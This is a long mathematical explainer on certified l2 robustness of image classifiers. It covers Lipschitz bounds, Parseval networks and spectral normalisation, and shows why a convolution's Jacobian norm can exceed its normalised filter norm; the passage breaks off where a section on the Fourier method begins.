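# Certified l2 robustness from Parseval networks and spectral normalisation, and why a normalised convolution filter has a Jacobian norm of at least one

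## How a bound on each layer gives a certified radius

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier change its prediction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes too faint for a person to notice could make image classifiers produce a wrong label. Researchers have since proposed many defences, usually supported by evidence that current attacks fail against them, but better attacks broke many of these defences soon after publication. A certificate is a number, computed for one input, such that no perturbation smaller than that number can change the prediction, whatever attack produces it.

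*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares what several methods for producing such numbers require. Exact verification turns the network into a system of constraints and solves it, but this problem is NP-complete for common networks and therefore impractical for large ones. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs neither a solver nor a vote, because its scores cannot change faster than a known rate. That rate and the gap between the two highest scores determine a safe distance, and a single forward pass gives the gap.

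Parseval networks and spectral normalisation both try to hold that rate down by limiting how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method, and the second became popular as a way to train image generators. For a convolution layer, "the layer's weights" could mean either of two different matrices, and only one of them has the norm that the certificate needs.

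### Lengths, rates and stretching

The l2 norm of a vector, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, the size of the attack is ‖δ‖. Other norms, such as the largest absolute entry, can also measure an attack, but a certificate for one norm is generally not a certificate of the same size for another.

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

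‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The function x ↦ 3x has constant 3. The absolute value has constant 1. The function x² has no finite constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit. Any number larger than the Lipschitz constant also satisfies the inequality, so it is a valid bound, and a valid bound is all that a certificate requires. A number below the true constant is worthless for the purpose, however close it comes.

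The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector in l2. It equals the largest singular value of W. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and they are also the half-lengths of the axes of the ellipsoid that W maps the unit sphere to. A fully connected layer computes Wx + b. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the outputs at x and x′ differ by W(x − x′), and the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖W‖.

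The lengths of a matrix's rows do not determine its spectral norm. A matrix with two identical rows (1, 0) has rows of length 1, but it maps the input (1, 0) to (1, 1), which has length √2. With a hundred such rows, the output would have length 10. Cisse and colleagues raise this objection to weight normalisation, which controls only the length of each row and so does not limit the spectral norm unless the rows are orthogonal.

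### Kernel, filter matrix and Jacobian

A convolution layer slides a small window over the image and computes weighted sums of the values inside it, with the same weights at every position. These learned weights form the kernel, whose four dimensions are output channels, input channels, height and width. Taking a spectral norm requires a matrix, and there are two natural ways to get one from the kernel.

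The filter matrix K is the kernel reshaped so that each output channel's weights form one row. The Jacobian J is the much larger matrix by which the layer maps a whole input image, laid out as one long vector, to a whole output image. (A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Because convolution is linear, its derivatives are the same at every input, and the Jacobian is simply the matrix of the layer.)

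In one dimension both fit on the page. Suppose there is one input channel and one output channel, the kernel is (a, b, c), the input has four values, and zeros pad the two ends. Then

```
K = [ a  b  c ]

    [ b  c  0  0 ]
J = [ a  b  c  0 ]
    [ 0  a  b  c ]
    [ 0  0  a  b ]
```

The output is Jx. One can also obtain it from K, but only after copying the input into overlapping windows, an operation that Cisse and colleagues write as U:

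```
       [ 0   x1  x2  x3 ]
U(x) = [ x1  x2  x3  x4 ]
       [ x2  x3  x4  0  ]
```

The product K·U(x) lists the same four outputs. K maps each window to one output position, while J maps the whole image to all four outputs. An attacker perturbs the image, and a value in the middle of the image appears in three windows.

The two norms differ. When a = b = c = 1, ‖K‖ is √3, about 1.73, and ‖J‖ is about 2.62. A reader can check the value of ‖J‖ by applying J to the vector (1, 1.618, 1.618, 1), which multiplies each entry by about 2.618. Dividing the kernel by √3 reduces ‖K‖ to 1 but ‖J‖ only to about 1.51.

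It can be tempting to use K because it is much smaller than J. A layer with 3 × 3 windows, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has a K of 64 rows and 576 columns. On images of 32 × 32 positions, its J has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or over four billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Notation can also lead readers to confuse the two. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) use θ for both a dense layer's weight matrix and a convolution kernel, and give the layer's constant as ‖θ‖ in both cases. They explain that ‖θ‖ means the norm of the associated linear operator, which for a convolution is J, but a programmer who misses this and computes the norm of the stored array, flattened to a matrix, gets ‖K‖.

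### Layer constants multiply

A feed-forward network is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output. Suppose g is applied first, with Lipschitz constant L_g, and f second, with constant L_f. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs from g are at most L_g·d apart, and their outputs from f are at most L_f·L_g·d apart. The composition therefore has a constant of at most L_f·L_g. Repeating this argument layer by layer shows that the whole network's constant is at most the product of all the layers' constants.

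This layer-by-layer idea comes from Section 4.3 of Szegedy and colleagues' paper. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits that section with what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. Cisse and colleagues also trace the idea of regularising the layers' spectral norms to that section, but remark that it came with no experiment, no algorithm and no clear conclusion on convolution layers. The last criticism is a little harsh, because Section 4.3 does give a formula, in terms of the kernel's Fourier transform, for the norm of the convolution itself, which is ‖J‖ rather than ‖K‖.

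Szegedy and colleagues also computed the layer bounds for AlexNet, the eight-layer image classifier from 2012. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, an average factor of five or six per layer. No single layer looks alarming, but the product is so large that the resulting certificate is useless. They correctly concluded that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out.

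The product has to include a bound for every operation between the input and the scores, even those without weight matrices. The table lists the usual operations.

| Operation | Lipschitz constant or valid bound |
| --- | --- |
| Fully connected layer with weights W | ‖W‖ |
| Convolution | ‖J‖ |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 |
| Max pooling, each value in at most n windows | √n |
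| Average pooling, separate 2 × 2 windows | 1/2 |
| Residual sum x + f(x), where f has constant L | 1 + L |
| Convex combination αx + (1 − α)f(x), with α between 0 and 1 | α + (1 − α)L |
| Concatenation of f(x) and g(x) | √(L_f² + L_g²) |

ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it never moves two values further apart. Luo and colleagues list the Lipschitz constants of other activation functions and correct some errors in earlier papers. For example, the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, not 1. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, has a constant slightly above 1, which matters little in one layer but multiplies to about 3.4 over ten layers.

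Pooling reduces each window of values to one number. The maximum of a window cannot change by more than the value in it that changes most, so max pooling over separate windows has constant 1. For overlapping windows, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that if each input value enters at most n windows, the constant is at most √n times that of a single window. Szegedy and colleagues treated max pooling as contractive, meaning that it never increases a distance, but AlexNet's pooling windows overlap, being three wide and two apart. One input value can be the maximum of four windows at once, so each such pooling layer can double the norm of a perturbation.

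Residual networks add a layer's input x back to its output f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant L, then by the triangle inequality x + f(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L, and it reaches that value when f is multiplication by L. A residual block therefore has a bound of 2 when L = 1, and sixteen such blocks in sequence have a bound of 2^16 = 65,536. To avoid this growth, Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a convex combination αx + (1 − α)f(x), whose constant is at most α + (1 − α)L, which is at most 1 whenever L is.

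Normalisation layers are the layers people most often leave out of the bound. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, γ/√(σ² + ε), where γ is a learned scale, σ² the channel's average variance and ε a small constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these numbers in absolute value. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ = 1 contributes a factor of 10, which may undo the effect of training on the preceding weights. Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the constant of a network with normalisation layers can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most one, and even if the activations are linear. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to certify networks that used Parseval or spectral-norm regularisation, and named the uncounted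 batch normalisation as one of two reasons the certificates were weak.

A few operations are not in the table because no finite bound holds for them. The main one is standard dot-product attention. Its sensitivity grows with the size of its input, much as the slope of x² does, so the argument below does not apply to an ordinary transformer.

### From the rate to the radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores before any softmax, and let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F. The network predicts the class y with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest.

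Now add a perturbation δ. Let p be the change in the score of class y and q the change in the score of some other class j. These are two entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so

p² + q² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

What matters for the prediction is the difference between the two scores, which changes by p − q. Since (p − q)² + (p + q)² = 2(p² + q²), it follows that (p − q)² ≤ 2(p² + q²), and therefore

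|p − q| ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The worst case is q = −p, in which the leading score falls exactly as much as its rival rises. Before class j can overtake class y, the difference between them has to shrink from at least the margin to zero. No perturbation smaller than

radius = margin / (√2 · L)

can achieve that. Tsuzuku and colleagues state this as their first proposition, and Brau and colleagues give a version for other norms, in which a different root of 2 takes the place of √2.

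The factor √2 improves on the factor 2 given by a cruder argument, which assumes only that each score separately changes at rate at most L. Under that assumption, the first score could fall by L‖δ‖ while the second rises by L‖δ‖, so the divisor becomes 2L. The vector form rules that case out because it bounds the two changes together, as a vector of length at most L‖δ‖.

Suppose the scores are 2.1, 0.7 and −0.3, and L = 1. The margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is 1.4/1.414 = 0.99. If the only available bound were L = 10, the certified radius for the same scores would be 0.099. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten would raise both the margin and L tenfold and leave the radius unchanged, so a large margin doesn't indicate robustness unless L is also known.

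### A sharper form for the last layer

If the scores come from a fully connected last layer, there is a better certificate at almost no cost. Write F(x) = W h(x) + b, where h is the rest of the network with constant at most L_h, and let w_y and w_j be the rows of W for the two classes. The difference between the two scores is then (w_y − w_j)·h(x) plus a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths), it changes at a rate of at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · L_h. The certified radius becomes the smallest value, over all other classes j, of

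(F_y − F_j) / (‖w_y − w_j‖ · L_h).

This is the second proposition of Tsuzuku and colleagues, and the one they used in their experiments. It is never worse than the first if the first uses L = ‖W‖ · L_h, because the distance between two rows is at most √2‖W‖. It can be much better when the rows for two classes point in similar directions, as the rows for two breeds of dog might. For example, if the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and L_h = 1, then ‖W‖ is about 1.34 and the first proposition divides the margin by 1.90. The second divides it by the distance between the rows, which is only 0.63, so the radius is three times as large.

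If the rows are orthogonal and have length 1, any two are exactly √2 apart, ‖W‖ is 1, and the two formulas agree. In general, though, the class that limits the radius need not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower score may have a row much further from w_y. A correct implementation therefore takes the minimum over all classes.

### What a radius of 36/255 means

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lists 36/255, or about 0.141, among the l2 test radii commonly used for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-Imagenet. The radius is written as a fraction of 255 because image files store brightness as whole numbers (grey levels) from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to the range from 0 to 1.

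A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of l2 size 0.141 evenly over all of them changes each by 0.141/√3,072 = 0.0025, or about 0.65 of one grey level, which is less than the smallest step the file format can represent. The attacker can instead change a single value by 36 levels, a hundred values by 3.6 levels each, or 1,296 values, somewhat under half the image, by one level each. All of these changes are faint, so the test radius is modest. For a network with L = 1, a margin of 0.2 is enough to certify it.

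A prediction can be certified at this radius and still be wrong. If the network classifies a cat as a dog with a margin of 1.4, it is guaranteed to classify every nearby image as a dog too. The standard measure, certified robust accuracy, therefore counts a test image only if the prediction is correct and the certified radius is at least the stated size. Suppose a network classifies 80 out of 100 images correctly, and 65 of those 80 have a certified radius of at least 36/255 (about 0.141), as do 10 of the misclassified images. Its certified robust accuracy at 36/255 is 65%, because the 10 misclassified images don't count.

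The certificate is also only a lower bound on the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes, and the true distance may be much larger. Brau and colleagues stress that a network may be hard to deceive even if there is no way to prove it, and that a linear classifier, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance, may have valid but tiny certificates. The 15 correctly classified images whose certified radius is too small may or may not have an adversarial example within 0.141.

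### How loose the product can be

Certificates for ordinary networks are small mainly because the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can far exceed the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.1) keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and diag(0.1, 1) does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but applying both shrinks each coordinate to a tenth, so the true norm is 0.1. The bound covers the worst case, in which both layers stretch the same direction most, but here the two directions are at right angles.

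The activation functions also loosen the bound. For example, a network might map a number x to the pair (x, −x), apply ReLU, and add the two results. Each linear step has norm √2, so the bound is 2. But at least one of the two values is always zero after the ReLU, so the network computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the bound is on a small convolutional network. For an ordinarily trained model, their upper bound on L was 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere in the input space. The true constant is at least as large as that gradient, so the bound is too large by a factor of at most 39.9. Replacing the global constant with a local one, valid only near the given input, increased the radius by a factor of 1.13. The smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack could find was 1.82 times this local radius. Nearly all the looseness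 therefore came from the bound on the constant, and little from using one constant for the whole input space.

The looseness depends partly on how the network is trained. When the same authors trained the network with the bound in the loss function, the ratio fell from 39.9 to 1.42. Similarly, in a CIFAR-10 network that Leino and colleagues trained for certification, the upper bound was 15.8 and the largest rate of change they found was 11.0. They also prove that if one classifier can certify a finite set of points with local constants, some other classifier makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with its global constant. The proof constructs such a function but does not show that training will find it. Layers that preserve every length remove one source of looseness, because orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally and their product has norm exactly 1.

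A loose bound on a layer shrinks the certified radius, but the certificate remains true. If the factor used for a layer is too small, however, the radius can be too large and the certificate false. For example, the one-dimensional kernel from earlier, scaled so that ‖K‖ = 1, has ‖J‖ = 1.51. In a stack of ten such layers with ReLUs between them, the input that each layer stretches most has only positive entries, so it passes through every ReLU unchanged, and the stack's true Lipschitz constant is about 62. The product of the ten filter norms is 1, so a radius computed from it would be about 62 times larger than the true constant justifies.

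## Why a filter scaled to norm one has a Jacobian norm of at least one

In the ten-layer stack just described, every filter had norm one, yet every layer could still stretch an input by 1.51. Different weights could have brought that factor down to one, but not below it. Let k be the width of the kernel. If the window moves one position at a time (stride one) over an image at least as wide and as high as the kernel, then

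‖K‖ ≤ ‖J‖ ≤ √k · ‖K‖ in one dimension,

‖K‖ ≤ ‖J‖ ≤ k · ‖K‖ for k × k windows.

Dividing a 3 × 3 kernel by ‖K‖ therefore gives a layer with a Lipschitz constant between 1 and 3. The lower bound has two short proofs. The first uses the fact that K appears inside J, and it works for any number of channels. The second uses frequencies and also shows what makes the norm exceed one.

### K is a block of J

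Suppose a layer has one input channel and two output channels, with kernels (a, b, c) and (d, e, f). The input has four values, with zeros beyond both ends. J then has eight rows, two for each output position. The two rows for the second position look like this:

```
K = [ a  b  c ]      rows of J for position 2 = [ a  b  c  0 ]
    [ d  e  f ]                                 [ d  e  f  0 ]
```

Deleting the last column leaves K. In any convolution layer, we can likewise get K from J by keeping only the rows for one output position and the columns for the input values in its window. The columns may be in a different order, but this does not affect the norm. In the layer from the previous section, with 3 × 3 windows, 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, K consists of the entries where 64 of J's 65,536 rows cross 576 of its 65,536 columns.

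A block of a matrix cannot have a larger spectral norm than the whole matrix. To prove this for K and J, let v be a vector of length one that K stretches by a factor of ‖K‖. Build an image that contains v in that one window and zeros everywhere else, so the image also has length one. The layer's output at the chosen position is Kv, which has length ‖K‖, and the outputs at other positions can only add to the total length. J therefore stretches this image by at least ‖K‖, so ‖J‖ ≥ ‖K‖.

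This argument holds for any padding, stride or number of channels, provided that at least one output position has its window entirely inside the image. Deep in a network, there may be no such position, because four halvings reduce a 32 × 32 image to 2 × 2, which is too small for a 3 × 3 window. In one dimension, for example, the filter (1, 0, 1)/√2 has norm one. On an input of only two values with zero padding, each output uses just one of the two outer weights, and the layer's norm is 0.71. Circular padding, in which the window wraps round from one end of the input to the other, can reduce the norm even further. With the filter (1, 0, −1)/√2 on two values, both outer weights multiply the same value and the results cancel, so the output is always zero.

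Tsuzuku and colleagues state the inequality, with this condition on the image size, as Corollary 1 of their 2018 paper. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives the block argument for stride one with zero or circular padding. The observation is simple, so someone may well have made it before 2018.

Another block of J consists of the columns for one input position away from the edges and the rows for all outputs whose windows contain it. This block is a different reshaping of the same kernel, with one column per input channel. Its norm is also a lower bound on ‖J‖, and sometimes a much better one. The first layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 7 × 7 windows, 3 input channels and 64 output channels. For this layer, Singla and Feizi (2019) report in *Fantastic Four* that ‖K‖ is 4.1, the norm of the other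 reshaping is 11.0, and ‖J‖ is 15.9.

### The same bound from frequencies

For one channel with circular padding there is an exact formula for ‖J‖. Arrange n input positions in a circle, and consider the wave that completes f cycles around it. In complex notation its value at position t is e^(2πift/n). A filter with weights w₀, …, w₍k−1₎ turns this wave into

Σⱼ wⱼ e^(2πif(t+j)/n) = H(f) · e^(2πift/n), where H(f) = Σⱼ wⱼ e^(2πifj/n).

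The output is the same wave multiplied by the number H(f), the frequency response. Every input is a sum of n such waves, so the convolution multiplies the coefficient of each wave by its own H(f), a result known as the convolution theorem.

Parseval's identity says that the sum of squares of a signal equals the average squared size of its discrete Fourier coefficients. It holds because the n waves are orthogonal and equally long. Since the convolution changes each coefficient by the factor H(f), it stretches an input most when the whole input consists of the wave with the largest response. Therefore

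‖J‖ = the largest |H(f)|.

Now apply Parseval's identity to the filter itself, filled up with zeros to length n. Its Fourier coefficients are the responses H(f), apart from their order, so

w₀² + … + w₍k−1₎² = the average of |H(f)|² over the n frequencies.

Expanding |H(f)|² gives a sum of terms wⱼ wₗ e^(2πif(j−l)/n). Averaged over all f, the exponential is 1 when j = l and 0 otherwise, so the average of |H(f)|² is the sum of the wⱼ². With one channel, K is a single row whose spectral norm is its Euclidean length, so this sum is ‖K‖². The average cannot exceed the largest |H(f)|², which is ‖J‖², so again ‖J‖ ≥ ‖K‖.

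The table shows the responses of four filters, each scaled to norm one, to waves with 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles around a circle of four positions.

| Filter | Sizes of the four responses | Average square | ‖J‖ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1)/√3 | 0.577, 1.291, 0.577, 1.291 | 1 | 1.291 |
| (1, 2, 1)/√6 | 1.633, 0.816, 0, 0.816 | 1 | 1.633 |
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 1.732, 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 | 1 | 1.732 |

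A norm-one filter's squared gain averages one over all frequencies, so the filter can amplify one frequency only if it weakens another. The filter (1, 0, 0) shifts the input and leaves the amplitude of every wave unchanged. The smoothing filter (1, 2, 1)/√6 removes the wave that alternates between +1 and −1, and it amplifies a constant input by a factor of 1.633. The amount by which ‖J‖ exceeds one therefore measures how uneven the frequency response is.

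With several channels, H(f) is a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. By the same expansion, the product of H(f) and its conjugate transpose, averaged over all frequencies, equals KKᵀ. The norm of an average is at most the largest of the norms being averaged, so the conclusion still holds. The proof in two dimensions is the same except that the waves run along both axes.

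### How far above one the norm can be

The upper bound comes from counting overlaps, as the bound for overlapping pooling windows did. Let x_p be the contents of the window at output position p. The output at p is K x_p, so

‖Jx‖² = Σ_p ‖K x_p‖² ≤ ‖K‖² · Σ_p ‖x_p‖².

At stride one, each input value appears in at most k windows in one dimension and at most k² in two. The last sum is therefore at most k‖x‖² in one dimension and k²‖x‖² in two, and taking square roots gives the factors √k and k.

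Averaging filters reach this limit. A 3 × 3 filter with nine equal weights has norm one when each weight is 1/3. On a constant image with circular padding, every output is 9 × 1/3 = 3 times the input, so ‖J‖ = 3. A positive constant image stays positive, so ReLUs between the layers don't change it. Ten such layers multiply it by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, even though the product of their filter norms is 1. On a 32 × 32 image, zero padding lowers each layer's norm only to 2.98, and the ten layers together still stretch some image by a factor of about 55,600.

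A larger stride leaves fewer overlaps between windows. With stride s, each input value appears in at most k/s windows per direction, rounded up, and that number replaces k in the two-dimensional bound. If the stride equals k, the windows do not overlap, so the upper and lower bounds are equal and ‖J‖ = ‖K‖. Normalising the filter then normalises the whole operation. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) proves the case where K is orthogonal. The layer is orthogonal too, because copying an image into separate windows only rearranges its values.

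Corollary 1 of Tsuzuku and colleagues bounds the norm of a convolution by the norm of the reshaped kernel times a constant that depends only on the kernel's size. They present it as a sharper version of an earlier result. Singla and Feizi published a bound of the same form the following year and believed they were the first to do so.

Trained layers sit well inside the range but not near its lower end. In the pretrained ResNet-18 that Singla and Feizi measured, dividing ‖J‖ by ‖K‖ gives between 1.65 and 2.72 for the sixteen layers with 3 × 3 windows. The geometric mean is about 2.3. For the 7 × 7 layer, where the limit is 7, the ratio is 3.86. By comparison, random matrix theory predicts a ratio of about 1.5 for a 3 × 3 layer with independent random weights and many channels, equally many in and out. The trained layers are thus more uneven than random ones. If someone scaled the sixteen 3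 × 3 filters to norm one and put the layers in a plain chain, the product of the true norms would be about 520,000. (ResNet-18 is not a plain chain, and nobody trained these weights for certification, but the ratios don't depend on how the filters are scaled.)

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) objects that it is unclear when the norm of the reshaped kernel approximates the norm of the convolution well, and that it is easy to construct cases where it does not. For stride one, the two inequalities show that the kernel norm can underestimate the convolution norm by a factor of up to k but never overestimates it, so a certificate based on the kernel norm can give a radius that is too large.

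A theorem in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) might seem to contradict this, because it states that the Jacobian norm of a convolution is approximately the norm ‖W‖ of its kernel. The derivation for circular padding follows the frequency argument above and correctly shows that ‖J‖ is the largest norm among the frequency matrices H(f). The last step equates this quantity with ‖W‖ without giving a reason. The equation is true by definition if ‖W‖ means the largest frequency response, but if it means the norm of the filter matrix, the averaging filter is a counterexample by a factor of three.

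The difference matters for the architecture bounds in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues bound the sensitivity of VGG16, an image classifier with thirteen convolution layers, by a product of such norms. All thirteen use 3 × 3 windows, so computing the product from filter matrices could give a number that is too small by a factor of up to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. Their experiments don't depend on this step, since they estimate each trained network's sensitivity directly from its gradients.

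### When the norm is exactly one

For a single channel, a filter scaled to norm one almost never gives a layer with a Jacobian norm of one. On an image at least 2k − 1 wide, this happens only if the filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1.

To prove this, suppose the filter has at least two non-zero weights. Place two copies of it over the input so that the first non-zero weight of one covers the same input value as the last non-zero weight of the other. No other non-zero weights overlap. Each copy is a row of J with length one, and the inner product r of the two rows is the product of the first and last non-zero weights, so it is not zero. The two rows therefore form a matrix of norm √(1 + |r|), which is greater than one. J contains this matrix, so ‖J‖ > 1.

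The two windows start at most k − 1 positions apart, so both fit into an image of width 2k − 1. For k × k kernels, "first" and "last" refer to row-by-row order, and the image must measure at least 2k − 1 in both directions. The proof works for zero and circular padding.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, state a closely related result as their Theorem 1. A single-channel convolution with stride one and circular padding preserves every length if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. They use this to justify replacing single-channel convolutions with plain shifts in a classifier built for certification. The theorem has no condition on the size of the image, and it needs one. On a circle of three positions, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) has the Jacobian

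```
J = [  2/3   2/3  -1/3 ]
    [ -1/3   2/3   2/3 ]
    [  2/3  -1/3   2/3 ]
```

Each row has length one, and the inner product of the first two is −2/9 + 4/9 − 2/9 = 0, as it is for the other pairs. The convolution therefore preserves the length of every input, even though its filter has three non-zero weights. The products can cancel because the circle is so short that any two windows overlap completely. On a circle of five positions, the same filter gives a Jacobian norm of 1.22.

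The gap in Hu and colleagues' proof is in the last step. They correctly derive from the frequency response that the squares of the weights sum to one and that the weights themselves sum to 1 or −1. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as if it held with equality, which would force all non-zero weights to be the same. Equality need not hold, since (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both conditions and its weights differ. The sliding argument proves the theorem for images at least 2k − 1 wide and high. The gap does not affect their network's robustness guarantee, which needs only the easy direction of the theorem, that a circular shift preserves lengths.

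Several channels allow much more variety. For example, a layer can rotate two channels into each other by 45 degrees, shift one of the results by one position and rotate back. Each of the three steps preserves length, so the whole layer does too. With windows of width two, its filter matrix (up to the signs that depend on the direction of rotation) is

```
K = [ 1/2   1/2   1/2  -1/2 ]
    [ 1/2   1/2  -1/2   1/2 ]
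```

All eight weights are non-zero, and with circular padding ‖K‖ = ‖J‖ = 1. This layer is an orthogonal convolution. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes orthonormal rows in K as necessary but not sufficient for an orthogonal convolution. For example, the filter (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives K a single row of norm one, but its Jacobian norm is 1.73.

Zero padding rules out most of these layers. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) contains the key step for one-dimensional layers that keep the input's length. If J has orthonormal rows, the rows for the first, middle and last positions all have length one. The windows at the two ends extend past the input, so their rows lack some of the weights in the middle row. The lengths can match only if those weights are zero, which leaves only the central ones.

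### Which normalisations the bound covers

Only some ways of normalising a filter imply a Jacobian norm of at least one. In the table, c is the number of output channels, the windows are k × k and the stride is one.

| Scaling | ‖K‖ afterwards | ‖J‖ afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by the spectral norm of K | 1 | from 1 to k |
| Scale each row of K to length one | from 1 to √c | from 1 to k√c |
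| Divide by the Frobenius norm of K | from 1/√c to 1 | from 1/√c to k |
| Divide by k times the spectral norm of K | 1/k | from 1/k to 1 |
| One channel: divide by the sum of absolute weights | from 1/k to 1 | from 1/k to 1 |

The first row is the usual form of spectral normalisation. It also describes the target of Parseval networks, whose training pushes the rows of K towards being orthonormal. Scaling each row to length one guarantees only that ‖K‖ is at least one. With 64 output channels and 3 × 3 windows, ‖J‖ can be as large as 24, which happens when all 64 rows are the same averaging filter.

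The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. With one output channel it equals the spectral norm, so the lower bound of one still holds. With more output channels it can be much larger than the spectral norm. A 1 × 1 convolution that copies each of its c channels has the identity as its filter matrix, with Frobenius norm √c. Dividing the filter by √c makes every singular value 1/√c, or 0.125 for 64 channels.

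Dividing a single-channel filter by its l1 norm, the sum of its absolute weights, keeps the Jacobian norm at or below one, because no frequency response can exceed that sum. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) lists an l1-based estimate as one of two ways to bound a convolution's norm. The estimate is exact when all weights have the same sign, but otherwise it can be too high. For example, (1, 1, −1)/3 has l1 norm one, but its Jacobian norm is at most 0.745.

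Shrinking the filter further after normalisation can also bring the Jacobian norm below one. In the fourth row of the table, this shrinking guarantees that ‖J‖ is at most one, so the filter norm gives a valid certificate with almost no computation. But for 3 × 3 windows, the true norm may be only a third of the bound. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) warns that such conservative bounds favour convolutions with small Lipschitz constants and so limit what the network can express.

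The lower bound applies to each layer, not to the whole network. For example, the filters (1, 2, 1)/√6 and (1, −2, 1)/√6 both have norm one and Jacobian norm 1.633, but the first removes the highest-frequency wave and the second removes the constant one. Applied in sequence, they are equivalent to the filter (1, 0, −2, 0, 1)/6, whose Jacobian norm is 0.667. A network of normalised filters can therefore have a Lipschitz constant below one, even though the product of its layers' Jacobian norms is at least one.

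### What the excess does to a certificate

A minimum of one per layer doesn't limit how robust a network can be. The previous section showed that rescaling the last layer leaves the certified radius unchanged, and in a ReLU network the same is true of every layer, because a ReLU passes a positive factor through unchanged. Multiplying the weights of each layer i by a positive number cᵢ, and adjusting the biases to match, multiplies all scores by the product of the cᵢ. The differences between scores and the bound on L are multiplied by the same product, so the radius stays the same.

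In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) prove a version of this for networks without biases. If the factors that scale the layers multiply to one, the network computes the same function, with the same derivatives at every input, so the certificate doesn't depend on how the total amplification is distributed over the layers.

Suppose each of ten convolution layers has filter norm 1 and Jacobian norm 2.3, roughly the typical ratio in ResNet-18, and the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant one. The product of the Jacobian norms is about 4,100. If an image has a margin of 500, its certified radius is 500/(1.414 × 4,100), or about 0.086. Dividing every layer by 2.3 would reduce L to one and the margin to about 0.12, which leaves the radius unchanged. The radius is less than 36/255, but the certificate is valid, and the floor of one has not reduced the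 radius.

Someone who mistook the filter norms for the layer norms would set L = 1 in the original network and report a radius of 500/1.414, or about 354. The distance between an all-black and an all-white CIFAR image is only √3,072, or about 55, so this radius would imply that no image could change the prediction. The error would be harder to notice in a smaller network. With two such layers, the reported radius would be about 5.3 times the radius that the product of the true norms supports, and it might look reasonable.

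Training can make the error worse. If the loss rewards large margins and the only constraint is ‖K‖ = 1, a layer with 3 × 3 windows can raise the margin by up to a factor of three by concentrating its response on the frequencies that separate the classes. The reported L would not change, so this amplification would look like added robustness. If the loss used the true ‖J‖, L would rise too, and robustness would improve only if the margin grew by a larger factor than L.

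## How to measure the true norm of a convolution layer

A certificate requires ‖J‖ itself or an upper bound on it. The simplest way to compute ‖J‖ is to build J one column at a time. With the layer's bias switched off, the output for an image with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere is one column of J, and repeating this for every input value gives the whole matrix. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then gives the matrix's singular values, the largest of which is ‖J‖. The result is exact for any padding and any stride, but the method is practical only for small layers. With n × n positions and c channels in and out, J has n²c rows and columns, and the SVD takes time proportional to (n²c)³. For the layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, J would take up 17 gigabytes and the SVD would take at least 10¹⁴ operations.

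The faster methods avoid building J. They differ in their assumptions about padding and stride, and in whether they can underestimate the norm.

### The Fourier method

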